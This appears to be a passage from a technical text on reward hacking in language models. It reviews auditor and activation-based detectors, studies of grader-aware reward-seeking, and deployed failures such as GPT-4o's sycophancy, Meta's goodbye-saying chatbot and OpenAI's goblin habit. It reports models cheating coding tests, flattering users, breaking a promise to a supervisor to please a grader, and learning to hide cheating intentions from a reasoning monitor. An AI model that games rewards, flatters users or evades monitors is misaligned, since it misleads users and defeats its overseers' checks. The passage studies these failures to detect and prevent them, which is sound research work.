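A classifier trained on planted failures learns only the failures its designers thought of. Adversarial auditing uses a second model to find new ones. Beigi and colleagues trained a hacker model to earn high scores from a fixed reward model without being detected. They also trained an auditor model to distinguish the hacker's undeserved high scores from deserved ones, using the reward model's activations. As the hacker found ways to evade the auditor, they trained the auditor on the new examples.

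The final auditor had these error rates with Llama 3.1 8B:

| Kind of reward hacking | False alarms on good answers | Missed exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Excessive length | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Cheating on coding tests | 5.6% | 5.2% |

How often the auditor's alarms are correct depends on how common exploits are. If 100 of 10,000 answers were sycophantic exploits, the auditor would flag 91 of them and 673 of the good answers, so only 12% of its alarms would be correct. If 4,000 of the answers were exploits, 90% of the alarms would be correct. The auditor is therefore more useful for measuring an established problem than for finding the first few bad answers.

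The error rates may also be too low. The auditor's training examples of good answers came from a preference dataset, while the bad ones came from the hacker, so it could have learned to recognise the source of an answer as well as its quality. Beigi and colleagues also report an average AUC of 0.82. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen exploit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good answer, and guessing would give 0.5. The error rates in the table imply an AUC of at least 0.85 for every kind of hacking, so the two sets of results can't come from the same test.

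### Signs that the policy has learned about its grader

Other detectors examine the policy instead of the reward model. A policy may learn that a loophole exists before it regularly exploits it. In their study of proxy internalization, Beigi and colleagues showed the coding model a fixed set of programs that passed the incomplete tests by cheating. At regular intervals during training, they asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and what loophole it used. The warning score was the share of programs for which the model showed a good understanding of all three.

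The warning score passed 0.35 at about step 124, roughly 40 steps before the model's cheating reached a sustained rate of 25% at about step 164. The score also contained information about later cheating that the current cheating rate did not. Among checkpoints that cheated less than 5% of the time, the cheating rate 20 steps later was 5% for those with low warning scores and 37% for those with high scores.

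Reading the model's written reasoning was less informative than asking it questions, because the reasoning omitted about a third of the understanding of loopholes that the questions revealed. The model's activations gave slightly earlier warning than its answers. Removing the relevant patterns from the activations reduced cheating by 26 percentage points, which suggests that those patterns contributed to the cheating.

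The 0.35 threshold describes results already observed, whereas a developer would have to choose one in advance. A high score also doesn't mean that the model is cheating. The score measures what a model knows how to do, and a model that can explain a cheat could also be a good code reviewer. When the researchers switched to the complete tests at about step 180, cheating fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73. An alarm based on the score would have kept sounding, but it would still have been a useful warning, because when the incomplete tests returned 80 steps later, cheating reached 25% within 22 steps.

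Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested more directly whether a policy acts on its beliefs about the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they define reward-seeking as the degree to which those beliefs change a model's behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides. In one set, the grader prefers a certain coding style and users prefer the alternative. The other set reverses these preferences. If both copies follow the grader, they will write code in different styles.

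Stating the preferences in the prompt would be simpler, but a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. Describing only the grader's preference would be ambiguous, because the model might infer that users want the same thing.

The method showed a large change during training of OpenAI's o3 model, in a run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the job. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one rewarding task completion and the other honesty:

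| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it read any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded completion. The documents' main effect was therefore to make it keep its promise when they said the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the kept promises might conclude that the model was honest.

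To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the first and third correctly, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's preference for the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes a change between checkpoints more convincing evidence than a single measurement.

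They also tested models that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The reward-hacking Kimi shifted less than the ordinary gpt-oss, so no single threshold would work for both.

This method is too slow for continuous monitoring, since the main o3 experiment needed 36 retrained copies of each checkpoint. It also can't show whether the current reward is wrong, because a reward-seeking model behaves well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

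Monitoring activations is more practical during training. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. This figure isn't a rate of reward hacking, because a model can be aware of a grader without misbehaving.

### Keeping the detector out of the reward

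Once a detector works, it is tempting to lower the reward of every answer it flags. Beigi and colleagues did this by multiplying the reward by a power of the auditor's estimate, between 0 and 1, that the answer was genuine:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x,y)=r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

A larger γ increases the penalty. The formula works only with positive rewards, since multiplying a score of −2 by 0.1 would raise it to −0.2. With Llama 3.1 8B, sycophancy fell from 68% under ordinary RLHF to 36%, while the helpfulness score hardly changed.

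This result is encouraging, but the auditor is now part of the proxy, so training will favour whatever it misses. If a policy writes 16 sycophantic exploits and the auditor misses each with an independent probability of 8.6%, the chance that it misses at least one is 76%. A missed exploit keeps most of its reward, so training makes similar answers more common.

Beigi and colleagues kept the auditor fixed during this training. They argue that the auditor could withstand an ordinary policy because it had already faced a hacker trying to evade it. Their argument depends on the hacker having searched more thoroughly than the policy will, which is less likely with longer training runs or stronger policies.

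OpenAI researchers observed this problem with a monitor that read a model's reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, and it learned to hide the intention while continuing to cheat. They recommended against applying strong training pressure to the reasoning. OpenAI had said when it released its o1 model in 2024 that it could not train the model's reasoning to follow policies or user preferences if it wanted to monitor that reasoning. That statement publicly committed OpenAI to keeping one kind of monitor out of the reward, but it doesn't cover detectors that use activations.

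When a detector raises an alarm, it is safer to stop training, find the cause and correct the labels, tests or reward model than to add the detector to the reward. Restarting until a run sets off no alarm still selects somewhat for failures the detector misses, but choosing among a few runs applies much less pressure than rewarding millions of answers. A developer who puts a detector in the reward should keep another outside it, preferably one that uses different data and a different kind of signal.

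### From known failures to unknown ones

Researchers can calculate a detection rate only if they know which answers are failures, so most of these tests use failures they planted or chose. Several studies also tried their detectors on failures that differed from the training examples:

| Detector | Result on familiar failures | Result on new failures |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder classifier for added phrases | 93.9% accuracy | 83.1% with differently worded phrases |
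| Autoencoder classifier for paraphrases | 94.6% accuracy | 72.5% with paraphrases by Claude instead of GPT-4o |
| Auditor trained on sycophancy or length | AUC of about 0.8 | 0.75–0.77 on the other of these two, 0.55–0.58 on coding cheats |

The detector did worse the less a new failure resembled the old ones. An auditor that could recognise flattery was barely better than chance at recognising code written to cheat its tests. Unforeseen failures could be just as different, so detection rates for planted failures probably overestimate how often detectors would catch unforeseen ones.

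Part of the loss comes from the choice of threshold. On the new phrases, the autoencoder classifier still had an AUC of 0.975, so it nearly always scored the altered pairs as more suspicious than the originals, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A developer could correct the threshold with labelled examples of the new failure, but has none while the failure is still unknown.

Methods that assume less about the failure should generalize better. Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't depend on a particular loophole, and it detected a change in both reward-hacking models, though the change in Kimi was small. Human comparisons can reveal any failure that people notice and that is common enough to affect the sample. Simple counts can also reveal unexpected behavior, as when a word-level audit traced a deployed model's habit of mentioning goblins.

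Developers can estimate how well a detector would handle unexpected failures by excluding a whole family of failures while building it, then testing it on that family. An even better test would be for a separate team to plant failures without telling the detector's developers.

A detector's test results should determine how much reassurance a developer takes when it raises no alarm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a proxy is failing, and the detector gives a false alarm in 5% of sound runs. If it catches 90% of failing runs, the absence of an alarm reduces the chance of failure to 4%. If it catches only 20%, because the failure is unfamiliar, the chance is still 27%. An alarm from this weaker detector would still raise the chance of failure to 63%, which can justify stopping a run, even though the absence of an alarm would not be enough to justify continuing.

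## Failures observed in deployed products

Some failures get past all of a developer's checks and are discovered only after release. OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two. In April 2025, an update made ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew the update within days. From late 2025, a reward for playful writing led several of its models to mention goblins far too often.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

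OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. Engineers test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one model. During reinforcement learning, the company scores each answer with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight of each signal affects how the model behaves.

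The April update to GPT-4o combined changes to memory, data freshness and the use of user feedback, among others. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

The update generally did well in automated tests before release. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version and the developer compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The users who got the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the users' approval and launched the update.

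The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had recognised the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about what it changed and what its tests found. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

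Changes that look harmless separately could together make the reward favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and three changes each shift the total by 0.4 points towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 0.6 points after any one change, but the flattering answer leads by 0.2 after all three. OpenAI published neither the real weights nor the results of versions that each left out one change, so the thumbs reward may or may not have been the main cause. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's earlier account, gave the simpler explanation that OpenAI had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

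The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both relied on users' immediate approval. The test also helped to choose the model. varunprajan's blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes a New York Times investigation in which four employees described how OpenAI tested a handful of versions on users. One version stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. Choosing a version this way is a mild form of best-of-n sampling, with users' approval as the proxy.

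OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and let some users try updates early and comment on them. It also promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results are good. That last promise addresses the mistake most directly, because the company overruled a warning in April.

### An experiment with users' reactions

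Researchers at Meta had the controlled comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight of this reward, and assigned users of the Meta AI chatbot to them at random:

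| Weight of the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Users react to only about one message in a thousand, so a 28% increase means roughly 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The smaller increase was only just statistically significant, and it is less certain than that suggests because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

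The reported 16% loss of helpfulness means little because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. The drop of 0.25 points corresponds to a labeler preferring the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

The goodbyes were reward hacking. People often add a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts began saying goodbye to users who had not finished, and in one conversation it did so turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

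This happened even though the reward model's average score had correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. A heart at the end of a conversation may express satisfaction with the whole exchange, but the reward model attributes it to the last message. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals.

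Han and colleagues found that answers became more cheerful and that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, but they did not measure sycophancy. Their experiment makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, because even a modest weight on users' reactions changed how the model responded to users.

### Preferring the model that flatters

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied whether people approve of flattery that harms them. They first measured how often 11 leading models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The prompts were requests for advice, statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, and posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

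The technology news site The Decoder describes one of these posts, by someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which is probably a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. The models' endorsement rate was 48% higher than people's on requests for advice, and they sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the harmful statements. Those three numbers average 49, and one can't calculate a relative increase for the Reddit posts because the human rate there was 0%.

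The human rate is 0% because the study chose posts on which the community had sided against the writer, though some individual readers may have agreed with the writer. The models' rates leave out answers that took no clear side. A typical model took a side on about 1,400 of the 6,560 harmful statements and explicitly approved of roughly one in ten of the full set.

The three experiments had 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined being in a dilemma taken from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other. The table shows how much higher or lower the average answers were with the flattering replies, on scales from 1 to 7:

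| Participants' answers | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +1.5 to +2.0 | +1.0 |
| I am willing to repair the relationship | −1.0 to −1.5 | −0.5 |
| The response was of high quality | +0.6 to +0.9 | +0.5 |
| I would come back for similar advice | +0.8 to +1.0 | +0.6 |

People rated the flattering replies more highly and were more inclined to come back, although those replies made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. The replies affected people's judgment about as much in a neutral, machine-like tone as in a warm one, so making a model sound less gushing would not solve the problem.

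The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from the critical replies. Nobody independently judged the real conflicts, so some participants may have had no reason to apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions, not their actions, and all the participants were in the United States.

For anyone using approval as a reward, the important result is the higher quality rating. It looks small. The confidence interval for the live chats implies that a randomly chosen rating of the flattering chatbot would beat one of the critical chatbot roughly 59% of the time, or a gap of 0.36 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. But optimization can turn a slight preference into near certainty. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the policy with the best possible penalised reward would multiply the odds of the flattering answer over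 the critical one by

$$e^{0.36/0.02}=e^{18}$$

which is more than 60 million. Real training stops far short of that policy, and other rewards may favour candour, but the pressure from approval always points the same way.

### How developers now weigh user feedback

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That helps only if long-term satisfaction isn't measured by whether people return. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more likely to say they would come back to the flattering chatbot. According to The Decoder's summary of the New York Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. Han and colleagues also report that retention is much harder for a reward model to predict than hearts. Asking people again once they know how the advice turned out, as in the hindsight experiments, would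 provide information that return rates don't contain.

The most detailed recent account is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use these characters more, but it based the main reward on trained annotators' choices between answers rather than on users' behaviour. Nie and colleagues considered users' signals too noisy even after extensive filtering, whereas they could control the quality of the annotators' labels.

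They experimented with five user signals, including hearts, thumbs and written complaints, but used only two: the predicted chance that the user would continue the conversation and the predicted chance of a thumbs-up. They used these only to help select example answers for the model to imitate. They say it is still unclear how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

Relying on annotators did not prevent overoptimization. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions, while a reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a week-long A/B test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning, and aim for a win rate of about 60% and no more than 65%. The next three versions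 stayed within that limit and did better, but the threshold is only a rule of thumb because it is based on one failure.

The A/B test caught this failure because it measured engagement, which was Meta's goal. It would not have caught flattery that kept people talking. Over the 15 versions, the share of answers with a preachy tone fell and the share with positive sentiment rose. Nie and colleagues count both changes as improvements, but a model that was becoming more sycophantic could show the same trends, and sycophancy was not among the main characteristics they tracked.

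Another option is to learn from what users write in reply. *WildReward* (2026) trains reward models on such feedback, such as a user pointing out an error in the previous answer. A specific correction is more informative than a thumbs-down, and a developer can sometimes check it. But a user who dislikes being contradicted may also reply that the model is wrong.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that, by OpenAI's own measurement, GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Two outside groups also found later models safer. University researchers reported a substantial improvement in GPT-5.2 over GPT-4o, and the non-profit lab Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. None of these results shows how much of the improvement came from changes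 in how OpenAI uses ratings.

### A reward that spread goblins

Developers can also introduce a fault through a reward they design themselves. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit of mentioning goblins and similar creatures through several generations of models. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the company did not find the numbers alarming.

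With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became hard to ignore. OpenAI found them concentrated in responses to users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so goblin mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest.

The instructions alone might have explained that, so OpenAI checked whether training was also responsible. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some of which mentioned a goblin or gremlin. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with these creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

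Comparing answers to the same task was important because it removed differences between tasks. Writing a fantasy game will produce more goblins than filling in a tax form, and the two tasks may earn different scores for reasons unrelated to goblins. Examining each reward signal separately then showed which one was responsible, whereas the total reward would have mixed them together.

OpenAI did not publish the number of datasets or the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with responses that mention creatures scoring higher in 16. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, those responses would score higher in at least 16 of 21 datasets by chance about 1% of the time.

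The comparison also can't show that the word itself raised the score. Answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were wittier in other ways. One could test this by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the same answer again. But the word can spread even if it didn't raise the score, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely along with everything in them.

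The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion but from a much lower starting point. One would expect this when a model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

Reused data probably spread the habit further. Developers often use answers a model wrote during reinforcement learning as examples for later training. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training examples and found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons appeared too often, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

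OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Retiring the personality reduced mentions of the creatures in GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

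The evidence about the cause is stronger here than for the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI identified a specific reward and compared answers under matched conditions. The role of reused data is less certain. OpenAI doesn't describe training a model without the reward or without the affected examples, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

### What incident reports can't show

Incident reports aren't enough to estimate how common a failure is. The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, but these two figures don't give a meaningful rate, because journalists hear about only some cases and some of the people identified might have had a crisis anyway.

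Researchers need a sample of ordinary conversations to estimate how often sycophancy occurs. Simon Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of how people ask its model Claude for personal guidance. The study found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and described these two subjects as exceptions. These figures depend on where one draws the line between support and sycophancy.

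Incident reports also rarely show what would have happened otherwise. Restoring the old GPT-4o showed that the update as a whole was at fault, but it could not separate the effect of the thumbs reward from the effects of the changes to memory or data. To do that, OpenAI would have needed to retrain the model several times, leaving out one change each time, and compare the results on the same prompts. The cause of harm to users is even harder to establish. Digital Trends counts at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o, but points out that a link between long conversations and a tragedy doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it.

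People can report only the failures they notice. The fault in the GPT-4o update was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise it in two days, and a model's mentions of goblins are easy to count. A model that agreed with its users slightly too often would show no such obvious sign. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments frequently described the flattering model as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Users are unlikely to complain about a fault that feels like good advice, so developers have to look for it in the conversations that users rated highly.
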